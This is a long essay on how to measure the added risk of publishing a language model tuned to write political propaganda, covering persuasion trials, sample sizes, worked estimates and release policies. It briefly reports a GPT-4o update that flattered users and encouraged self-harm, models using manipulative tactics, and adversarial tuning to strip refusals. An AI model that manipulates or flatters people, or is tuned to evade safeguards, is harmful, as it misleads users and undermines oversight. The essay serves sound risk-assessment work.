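"Disinformation" is too broad a threat to assess. Flooding a comment section, arguing with a voter in private and forging a letter from a ministry take different abilities, and tuning may improve only one of them. A usable description of the threat includes who would use the model, on whom and how. For example, a partisan group with no machine learning skills might use it for private conversations with undecided voters before a national election. These details are enough to determine the language, format and topics of the trial.

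The description should also state the operator's skill. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who only run existing software, skilled developers who can tune a model on one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. An assessor should write at least one scenario for ordinary users, because they are the least likely to already have an equivalent tool.

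Kapoor and colleagues define existing risk as the risk without open models, but for a tuned generator it has to include the risk from the model that is already public. Critics of this baseline would want a fixed, older one reported alongside it. The assessor then estimates how many posts or conversations propaganda operators manage now, how many people they reach, and how often platforms remove their accounts.

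A tuned model adds risk if existing defences work less well against it than against the public model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that platforms catch 60 of every 100 accounts that post the public model's text but only 40 of every 100 that post the tuned model's. The operation then keeps 60 accounts instead of 40, or 50% more, even if the new text is no more persuasive. Testers can measure this difference by running the same detectors, set to the same false-alarm rate, on text from both models.

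### The comparison groups

The evidence of marginal risk comes mainly from a trial with six groups. One group reads neutral text about the topic, and another reads propaganda written by people. The remaining four groups receive persuasive text from different models:

- the public model with a bare instruction to persuade
- the public model with the best instructions the testers can find
- the public model after cheap tuning by the testers
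- the candidate release, also with its best instructions

Suppose the human propaganda shifts opinion by 5 points more than the neutral text, and the four models shift it by 6, 8, 8.5 and 9 points, in the order listed. The table shows what each difference would mean.

| Comparison | Difference in points (invented) | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Human propaganda and neutral text | 5 | What operators achieve without AI |
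| Public model with a bare instruction and human propaganda | 1 | What a public model adds with little effort |
| Public model with best instructions and with a bare instruction | 2 | What anyone can gain by writing a better prompt |
| Cheaply tuned public model and public model with best instructions | 0.5 | What a moderately skilled operator could add alone |
| Candidate and public model with best instructions | 1 | What release gives someone who can prompt but not tune |
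| Candidate and cheaply tuned public model | 0.5 | What release gives someone who can tune |

A developer who compared the candidate only with the public model's bare-instruction version would report a gain of 3 points, but release gives an unskilled operator 1 point and a skilled one half a point. Measuring the cheaply tuned group also removes some of the guesswork about what operators could obtain without the release. The half-point figure already assumes that skilled operators would do such tuning themselves, so an assessor should not reduce it again for the chance that they would.

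The testers have to search for the best instructions separately for each model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people taking its side by 17.1 percentage points without the instruction and 12.7 with it. With three other companies' models, the instruction made little difference or helped slightly. After choosing the best instruction in a pilot, the testers should measure its effect on new participants, because chance usually inflates the winning instruction's pilot result.

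All six groups also need to be in the same trial. Chen, Kalla and Le planned to show some participants a campaign video against a higher minimum wage, but a technical fault displayed a blank page instead. They took the video's effect from an earlier study, which had measured it at 9.7 percentage points. After they adjusted for differences between the two sets of participants, the estimate fell to 5.9. That 3.8-point adjustment was larger than the differences a release decision is likely to depend on.

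A developer can't assume how human propaganda will compare with a model's. In Chen, Kalla and Le's test on immigration, where the video played, the models shifted the share of supporters by 20.3 points and the video by 13.5. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between text by models and text by people, though results varied widely between studies. Chen, Kalla and Le compared a video of at most a minute with a conversation that typically took seven turns, so the format may explain some of the models' advantage. To isolate the effect of who wrote the propaganda, a test should use human and machine texts of the same length and format.

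The estimate also depends on how persuasive the comparison text is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to a model, and others turned over cards that argued for the same side. The model's results were weakest on health topics, where the cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually effective. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so a trial on British adults is weak evidence about a generator meant for use in Hindi. These experiments tested the model in conversation, so they don't show how well it would write campaign material. Testing that requires separate groups who read posts or articles.

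### Blinding, outcomes and debriefing

Participants should not know which model they have been given. In an experiment with 2,144 people, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that warning them about a model's political bias made it less persuasive. If only the group given the tuned model saw such a warning, it could hide a real gain from tuning. The consent form can instead tell everyone that they may read persuasive text or talk to an AI model. The staff who check claims and exclude bad data should see code numbers in place of model names. The developer should publish the planned main comparison and the exclusion rules before the trial begins.

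Participants who leave midway can also distort the result. A model tuned on abusive text might drive some people away, leaving those it persuades most easily. Hackenburg and colleagues lost about 2 to 4 per cent of participants after assigning them to groups, with some signs that the rate differed between conditions. They repeated their analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and reached the same main conclusions.

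Opinion on a 0 to 100 scale should be the main outcome, but a trial can also measure small actions. After each policy discussion, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they would sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. Counting manipulative tactics in the text costs less, but it is a poor substitute for measuring opinions and actions. In their study, telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies that used such tactics from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but often made no detectable difference to what participants believed or did.

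These experiments involved deception because the campaign groups were fictitious. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and every session ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood. Researchers running a propaganda trial should also correct each false claim that a participant saw, so they need to check the claims before the debriefing.

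A thorough debriefing makes it harder to measure how long the effect lasts, because a correction should weaken it. Delaying the debriefing for a month would make the measurement easier but leave participants misled in the meantime. It is better to debrief them immediately and treat the follow-up result as a likely underestimate of a real operation's effect, since a real operation would never correct its own claims.

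### Sample size and testing for no meaningful increase

Let SD be the standard deviation of people's answers and D the smallest difference the trial should be able to find. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a true difference of that size with the usual two-sided 5 per cent test, each group needs

n = 15.7 × (SD/D)².

The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. Adding 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of reaching that threshold, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages.

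With a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial needs about 1,090 people per group to detect a difference of 3 points and about 9,800 to detect a difference of 1 point. Asking people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them reduces these numbers. In the British experiments, the standard deviation after adjustment was about 15 points, which would lower the group sizes to about 390 and 3,500.

A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that tuning had no effect. With 200 people per group and an SD of 25, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends almost 5 points either side of the measured difference. If the candidate scored 2 points higher than the public model, the difference would not be statistically significant, but a true gain of 6 points would still fit the data.

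The remedy is to choose a margin in advance, the largest tolerable gain, and to conclude that there is no meaningful increase only if the whole interval lies below it. Suppose a trial with 1,090 people per group finds a gain of 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 2.6. The candidate passes with a margin of 3 points but fails with a margin of 1. Under this rule, a small trial makes it harder to pass, so the developer has a reason to run a large one.

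If the true difference is zero, the formula above also gives the sample size for this test, with the margin in place of D. If the candidate really is slightly more persuasive, the requirement becomes

n = 15.7 × (SD/(margin − true difference))².

With a margin of 1 point and a true gain of 0.5 points, the trial would need about 39,000 people per group. Few developers could afford a trial that large, and those who can't should report that their trial was inconclusive.

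The developer can save money by assigning most participants to two groups, one using the candidate model and the other using the public model with its best instructions. The other groups can be smaller because they are for coarser comparisons. The developer should also name the main comparison in advance, because six groups allow 15 pairwise comparisons and at least one is likely to look reassuring. Even a clear pass shows only that the candidate is no worse than the baseline, and Lee and colleagues point out that nobody may ever have certified the baseline as safe.

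### Language models as readers and judges

Since trials of this size are expensive, developers may want to replace the participants with language models. The evidence so far suggests that simulated readers are useful for screening texts but can't rule out a small increase.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small commercial models imitate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The models' estimates of how much each message changed people's answers were off by about 9 points on average, roughly twice the error of ordinary regression models. The errors were largest for actions and smaller for beliefs. Some of the error might cancel out when simulated readers compare two generators, but the testers would have to confirm that with human readers. Unless it does cancel out, an average error of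 9 points makes simulated readers a poor basis for ruling out a gain of 1 to 3 points.

More realistic simulated answers did not make the estimates more reliable. When Li and Ji chose the prompt whose simulated answers most resembled people's real ones, the error in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine cases. A developer could easily make the mistake of trusting estimates because the simulated answers look realistic, since checking for realism doesn't require an experiment.

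*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, half of which had changed the original poster's mind. The models judged between 54 and 59 per cent of the replies correctly, where guessing would get 50. Like the posters, they favoured long replies with links to evidence. But the posters were also moved by new ideas and confident language, while the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models' judgments matched one another much more than they matched people's, so taking a vote among several models would not correct these errors.

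*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports better results for a model that scored how effective each side's arguments were in real debates. Its scores separated the exchanges that changed someone's view from those that did not. The task was probably easier, because the model seems to have been able to read the person's replies, which a developer doesn't have before running a trial.

Instructing a model to imitate a partisan adds another distortion. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such instructions made models' endorsements of political messages more polarised, especially when the messages used persuasion techniques. A panel of simulated partisans could therefore exaggerate how much a slanted message appeals to one side and repels the other.

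Model judges are more dependable for properties of the text itself. They can count refusals, find messages that argue for the wrong side and flag claims for a fact-checker. Simulated readers can help reduce fifty candidate prompts to five. The conversations being judged should come from real people where possible, because Akbulut and colleagues found that the model used manipulative tactics more often in synthetic dialogues than with human participants. Testers should also avoid any simulated reader that the developer used in training, since the generator may have learned to exploit its quirks.

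### Tuning the candidate further

People who download the model may improve it, so testing only the version to be published can miss part of the risk. OpenAI's worst-case study of its gpt-oss models is the best available template, though it covered biology and cybersecurity, not persuasion. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an adversary could tune the larger model to a capability level that OpenAI classes as high, which concerns total risk, and whether release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which concerns marginal risk.

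*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an adversary who has technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars but can't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this adversary, OpenAI's researchers trained one version of their open-weight model to stop refusing requests and others to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared these versions with existing open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" capability level. The tuned versions generally scored below o3. In biology they scored slightly higher than the existing open models on some tests, and in cybersecurity the extra training achieved little. An internal safety group reviewed the results, an outside organisation ran further biology tests, and OpenAI kept the misuse-tuned weights private.

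OpenAI tested the rival models only as published, but a persuasion study needs just one public model for comparison, so the testers can tune that model as well. They would add a seventh group, which reads text from the candidate after the same inexpensive tuning. If the tuned candidate beats the tuned public model, the release would give skilled operators a better starting point. If the two perform equally well, the candidate's advantage matters only to people who can't tune.

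OpenAI could score most of its tests automatically, but testing each new version of a propaganda model requires a new group of people. Simulated readers can help testers choose which version to test, provided that the testers then measure its effect on real people. The testers' budget should match what the attacker they have in mind could spend. A million dollars is a sensible assumption for a state service, but testers who spent that much would learn little about what a small partisan group could do with the weights.

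### How easily defenders could respond

New defences could reduce the added harm after release. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a short exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, their odds of being persuaded by an AI agent were 42 per cent lower than a control group's. If half the control group were persuaded, about 37 per cent of the trained group would be. The scenarios included a request for a donation and a hotel booking, so the benefit may not carry over to politics.

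This defence, like propaganda, can affect only the people it reaches. If the exercise cut the effect of propaganda by a quarter but only 4 per cent of the audience did it, the total effect would fall by 1 per cent. An assessor should count only the defences likely to exist during the period the estimate covers, and only for the people they would reach.

Removing the model from hosting sites may be more practical. Kapoor and colleagues discuss a similar case, sexual images made without the subject's consent. They think it is too late to stop general image generators from spreading, since these run on ordinary phones, but still feasible to crack down on models tailored to this abuse. Hosting sites could likewise remove a propaganda generator and leave the public model alone, although copies people had already downloaded would remain.

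### A worked estimate

The trial gives a difference in points, which the assessor then has to combine with the operator's reach. Let N₀ and e₀ be the number of conversations and the average effect with the public model, and N₁ and e₁ the same quantities with the tuned one. Let k be the share of the effect that persists and c, as before, counterfactual availability. If the operator adopts the released model, then

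added effect = (N₁ × e₁ − N₀ × e₀) × k × (1 − c).

The result is in opinion points, where one opinion point means that one person's view has moved by one point on the 0 to 100 scale. Suppose an operator holds 10,000 conversations and tuning raises the effect from 6 points to 9, as re-ranking did for the small Llama model in the British study. About 40 per cent of the effect persists for a month, and c is 80 per cent. Release then adds

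10,000 × 3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 2,400 opinion points.

Now suppose the tuned model needs so much less supervision that the operator can hold 20,000 conversations instead of 10,000. The total immediate effect rises from 60,000 points to 180,000, and release adds 120,000 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 9,600 opinion points. The extra conversations account for three-quarters of this, because each contributes the full 9 points rather than only the gain of 3. A one-third increase in conversations would add as much as the whole improvement in persuasiveness. A developer who tests persuasion but not editing time could therefore miss most of the added effect.

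The next table changes one input at a time from the 2,400-point case.

| Input | Starting value | Lower-effect value and result | Higher-effect value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with either model | 10,000 | 1,000: 240 | 100,000: 24,000 |
| Gain per conversation | 3 points | 0.45 points: 360 | 4 points: 3,200 |
| Persistence of the gain | 40% | 6%: 360 | 50%: 3,000 |
| Counterfactual availability | 80% | 95%: 600 | 50%: 6,000 |
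| Extra conversations due to tuning | None | None: 2,400 | 10,000: 9,600 |

The number of conversations matters most here because it is the least certain. Two of the lower values come from the British study. The gain of 0.45 points is the estimate for SFT alone, so it fits a release of fine-tuned weights without a reward model better than a gain of 3 points does. The 6 per cent is based on the assumption that the gain from tuning fades as fast as conversation's advantage over a written message did.

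Small errors in estimating counterfactual availability matter most when availability is high. Raising it from 50 to 55 per cent reduces the estimated added risk by a tenth, but raising it from 90 to 95 per cent halves the estimated risk. An assessor who argues that nearly every operator already has an equal tool therefore needs good evidence for the share who do.

Averaging the chances that operators have an equal tool can also mislead when those with greater reach are more likely to have one. Suppose a state service conducts 9,000 of the 10,000 conversations and has a 98 per cent chance of having an equal tool, while hobbyists conduct the other 1,000 and have a 10 per cent chance. Release then adds 216 opinion points through the state service and 1,080 through the hobbyists, or 1,296 in all. Using the simple average of the two chances, 54 per cent, would give 5,520. The assessor should calculate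 the effect for each kind of operator separately, then add the results.

The same calculation can also set the margin for the trial. If the developer would tolerate no more than 1,000 added opinion points, and tuning doesn't affect the number of conversations, the largest acceptable gain is 1,000 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 0.2), or 1.25 points. Someone still has to justify the 1,000-point limit. Opinion points are also only a proxy for harm, because moving someone one point on a parking charge is less serious than moving them one point on whether to accept an election result.

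### Ranges and expert estimates

The assessor has to rely on judgement for inputs that no trial can measure, such as the number of operators. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from SaferAI, shows how to do this systematically. It divides a scenario into the number of actors, their attempts per year, the chance that each stage succeeds and the damage from each success. For a propaganda scenario, an assessor might expect five groups to run four campaigns each a year, with half the campaigns surviving long enough to hold 1,000 conversations. Multiplying these estimates gives the 10,000 conversations used above, and a critic can dispute each estimate separately.

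Experts separately estimate a most likely value and a range for each quantity, then discuss their reasons and revise their figures. A computer then draws a value for each quantity from its range, calculates the resulting harm and repeats this thousands of times to show how often the harm would exceed any given level.

Using a range for each input can change the estimate as well as show its uncertainty. Suppose 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 conversations are equally likely. The middle value gives 2,400 opinion points, but the average number of conversations is 37,000, so the expected effect is 8,880. An assessor who enters a best guess for every input can badly underestimate the expected harm, because the rare large campaigns account for most of it. The ranges also show where more research would help. When reach is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, a second trial that measures persuasion more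 precisely will barely narrow the final estimate.

SaferAI developed the method mainly on cyberattacks but intends it to cover harmful manipulation too. It does not intend the method to cover diffuse harms that build up through long chains of effects. Loss of trust in genuine news may be one of these harms. If so, the assessor should describe it in words and leave it out of the total.

Good expert estimates are also hard to get. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that collecting them is slow and costly, that few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk, and that groups of experts disagree. Language models can produce coherent and plausible estimates for cyber risks, but nobody has yet shown that these estimates match real outcomes.

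The final document should give the range, the inputs that drive it and the assumptions that would change the decision if wrong. It should also state that the estimate covers only known kinds of misuse, a limit Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in their own framework. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change in a model's training, tools or method of release. An estimate made for sharing the weights with a few vetted researchers therefore doesn't justify posting them publicly a year later.

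## What developers and regulators do with such estimates

An estimate of added risk can change how a developer releases a model as well as whether it does. Suppose a developer will tolerate 1,000 added opinion points and estimates that posting the weights online would add 2,400. Public release would exceed the limit, but sharing the weights with a few laboratories might not. If one laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the expected addition is 24 points. With 30 laboratories, each with the same independent chance, the probability of at least one leak is about 26 per cent and the expected addition is about 620 points.

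If the plausible range is as wide as 240 to 24,000 points, the developer can't tell whether public release would exceed the limit. It then has a good reason to start with an option it can undo, and to publish more if early use turns out to be harmless.

### Release options compared

| Option | What misusers still lack | What defenders gain | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | The model and its outputs | Results and methods to examine | No, but misusers get little from it |
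| Sample outputs or a detector | The generator | Material for training and testing detectors | No |
| Weights for vetted researchers | The weights, unless someone leaks them | Full study by a small group | Partly: it can stop sharing, but copies remain |
| Hosted access | The weights, and use without oversight | Fresh outputs on any topic | Yes, apart from text already generated |
| Full weights | Nothing | Full study by anyone | No |

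Sample outputs may give defenders most of what they need, since OpenAI's best GPT-2 detector was trained on samples, without the generator's weights. Publishing a detector is riskier than publishing samples, because an operator can rewrite a text until the detector no longer flags it. A tool that scores how persuasive a text is would be riskier still, even if its developer meant it for moderators, because an operator could use it as a reward model or to re-rank the public model's replies.

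Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that hosted access also lets the developer limit how much each user generates. A limit of 5,000 texts a month would be enough for many experiments, but an operation that wanted 10 million posts in a month would need 2,000 accounts. The limit would do much less to stop someone who needed only a few forged letters.

Hosting can also widen access. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, while an 8-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer. Few hobbyists could run a tuned 405B model from its weights, but anyone with a browser could use a hosted one. Publishing an 8B model's weights removes the developer's control, and hardware costs do little to limit who can run the model.

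*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the difference in reversibility between hosted and open-weight releases. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

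Safeguards built into the weights are unlikely to prevent misuse of a propaganda model. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole scientific fields from the training data can produce durable safeguards, but that filtering out simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, does not. Persuasive writing seems closer to toxicity, because it draws on ordinary language skills that a useful model needs.

### Which developers assess persuasion

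OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, graded the risk of models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The company dropped the persuasion category in April 2025.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The outcome must also be impossible with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks did not meet these criteria.

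Propaganda that incites a massacre or discourages vaccination arguably meets the definition of severe harm, but it would be very hard to show that a model's text had caused the deaths, and harder still to predict them from a test. Lost trust or a slightly altered election result may never meet a threshold expressed in deaths and dollars, however much people care about it.

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. It prohibits customers from using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports standards and laws for labelling AI-generated content. It also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. These measures may work well for ChatGPT, but OpenAI can't use bans or investigations to stop someone who runs a tuned model on their own computer.

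Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its research categories, the risks it studies but does not yet track. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Under the new policy, a model tuned from one below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. That default is reasonable for most tuning but poorly suited to a model tuned specifically to persuade.

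Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

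Google's threshold for manipulation applies to changes that occur during interactions with the model, so a generator that only writes posts and articles seems to fall outside it. For biological and similar weapons, but not for manipulation, Google also has a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe.

Google uses both of the baselines that critics of marginal risk distinguish. It defines the harm at the threshold relative to a world without generative AI. When it decides whether to release a model that has reached the threshold, it also considers whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. If they are, it may judge the marginal risk to be low. So a model could count as dangerous under the first baseline and still be released because of the second.

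Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its manipulation tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on the experiments with human participants described in the previous section. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, gives manipulation more pages than either weapons or cybersecurity and includes testing by outside organisations. However, its chapter on misuse safeguards covers only weapons and cybersecurity. This suggests that Google did not think the model had reached the manipulation threshold, which would have required safeguards.

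Mowshowitz noted in 2025 that comparable policies at other laboratories had no persuasion category. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that Meta had released its Llama 4 models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework, and that the French developer Mistral had published only a system for moderating what users type. One company may therefore publish, with hardly any testing, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

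Outside researchers supply some of the missing evidence. But tests such as those in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* measure only whether a model complies with requests to persuade, so they can't show whether it has reached a threshold like Google's.

### Three zones for open weights

The most detailed policy for open weights is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI. It sets "red lines", outcomes that developers must not allow, in areas that include large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. It also sorts models into three zones.

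A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk from it, and from versions others might make of it, is broadly acceptable. The developer can release a green-zone model with fully open weights and ordinary documentation and monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't recall it, so hosting sites and others have to limit the damage.

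Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer of a propaganda-tuned model could follow the same sequence, with persuasion trials in place of security tests.

The framework is meant for models whose capabilities in dangerous areas approach the frontier. For models well below the frontier, Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures, such as simpler evaluations and self-governance by the open-source community. Because the framework's scope depends on capability rather than size, it could still cover a small model if tuning made that model as persuasive as the best general models.

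### Marginal risk in US policy

The US government adopted marginal risk as a way to decide whether to restrict open weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed indicators, and be ready to restrict access if risks grew. One indicator was how long open models take to match the capabilities of closed ones.

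NTIA used marginal risk to avoid treating open models more harshly than alternatives that are just as risky. It explicitly rejected the inference that releasing an unsafe model is wise whenever equally unsafe models exist. A developer therefore can't cite NTIA's report as general permission to release a model as unsafe as the worst one online.

NTIA found mixed evidence on disinformation. Open models might let more people produce it, but some researchers doubted that production was the bottleneck. NTIA thought the effect of open models depended partly on whether more material could overwhelm the platforms that moderate it.

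NTIA acknowledged that its cut-off of 10 billion parameters was a limitation, because small models were becoming more capable. It also noted that people had already made political deepfakes with open models below that size. NTIA also worried that the evidence needed to justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release, because most research examines models that are already public. A developer can avoid this problem for its own model by running a persuasion trial before release, but NTIA's report did not require anyone to do so.

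President Biden had ordered the report in a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues found that, as of July 2025, the US had no enforceable framework specifically for open-weight models.

### European rules on manipulation and modified models

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025.

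Under the Code, developers of these models must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Unlike OpenAI's policy, this definition doesn't require thousands of deaths.

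The Code also lets developers do less testing, for example by not bringing in independent evaluators, when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must create no materially different risks, score no higher on relevant quick tests, and have no known differences that could be expected to increase the danger. There must also be no good reason to think the reference model's own risk is unacceptable.

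This comparison is stricter than the usual argument from marginal risk, because showing that a model is no riskier than another dangerous model doesn't count. A propaganda-tuned model would probably fail the comparison even if tuning left its test scores unchanged, because its developer would know that the tuning was meant to make it more persuasive.

A separate rule determines when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 set the threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original. A standard approximation for training is

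computation = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens took an estimated 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Tuning all its parameters on 100 million tokens of propaganda would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The developer would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

Anyone who crossed the threshold with an 8B model would mainly have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, rather than test the model's persuasiveness. Light tuning of the 405B model would also fall far below the threshold, even though the original model exceeds the limit for systemic risk. The rule is based on how much computing the modification used, which is a poor indicator of how much the model's behaviour changed.

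### What an 8B propaganda model would trigger

Suppose a university team lightly tunes Llama 3.1 8B to write political propaganda and plans to publish the weights. The next table applies each rule or policy to that model. The company policies would bind the team only if it adopted them.

| Rule or policy | What brings a model within it | Would this model qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Severe risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | No |
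| Google's manipulation threshold | Changing beliefs and behaviour through interaction, with severe harm | Very unlikely |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Dangerous capabilities near the frontier | Only if tuning made it exceptionally persuasive |
| NTIA's definition | At least 10 billion parameters | No |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | No |
| EU duties for modifiers | More than a third of the original training computation | No |

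The AI Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An operator who built a deceptive chatbot from the weights might break that rule. It is much less clear that the team would break it by publishing the weights for research.

So the team could probably publish without showing anyone an estimate of the added risk. That may be the right result if supervised fine-tuning (SFT) added only half a point of persuasion, as the British experiment suggests for a model of this size. But the result would be the same if better tuning had added 5 points, because most of these rules depend on size, computation or catastrophic harm. Only the rules in the second and third rows could lead to a different result, and both are voluntary.

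### Platform rules and election law

One response is to leave small propaganda models to the rules on how people use them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Another EU law requires political advertisements to carry labels identifying their sponsors, and US law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections. These rules apply whether a person, a public model or a propaganda-tuned model wrote the text.

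Distribution is the limiting factor in most influence operations, so removing a network of fake accounts can stop a campaign even when no one knows which model it used. A rule against publishing tuned models would leave propagandists free to prompt public ones. It would also be hard to write without covering models that help charities raise money or candidates draft speeches.

Testing would be expensive for small developers. A trial that can detect a 1-point difference needs about 3,500 people in each of two groups. At $3 a person, it would cost $21,000, or 35 times the $600 that tuning a model might cost. A legal duty to run such a trial could stop a university team from publishing while having no effect on an anonymous developer abroad.

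Google recommends against very costly security protections for models that reach its manipulation threshold, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning is more convincing for a long campaign on public platforms than for a forged recording released the night before a vote.

The first argument against relying on these rules is that they miss some operations. Platforms can't easily see one-to-one persuasion in encrypted messages, and they don't control websites such as CopyCop's. Election law often covers paid advertising or money spent on campaigns, so it may not apply to unpaid posts about a vaccine or a war. Even where the law clearly forbids an operation, a court can do little to people who work for a foreign government and stay in their own country.

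These rules also take effect late. A platform can delete an account after it has posted, but the operator keeps the model and can open another account. Only the developer can keep the weights out of circulation altogether, and only before publishing them. If nobody asks for a comparison between the tuned model and the public one at that point, regulators will have little evidence to decide whether small tuned models need their own rule.

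The arguments for platform rules and election law are good reasons not to license every small model, but weaker reasons to publish one without testing it. As a middle course, hosting sites could ask developers who advertise a model as persuasive to report how its persuasiveness compares with that of the model they started from, and could restrict downloads when the gain is large or unknown. Hugging Face has had the means to restrict downloads since the GPT-4chan dispute. For small developers, a site could accept a cheaper trial that rules out only large gains. One meant to rule out a gain of 3 points, with about 390 people per group, would cost about $2,300 at the same rate.
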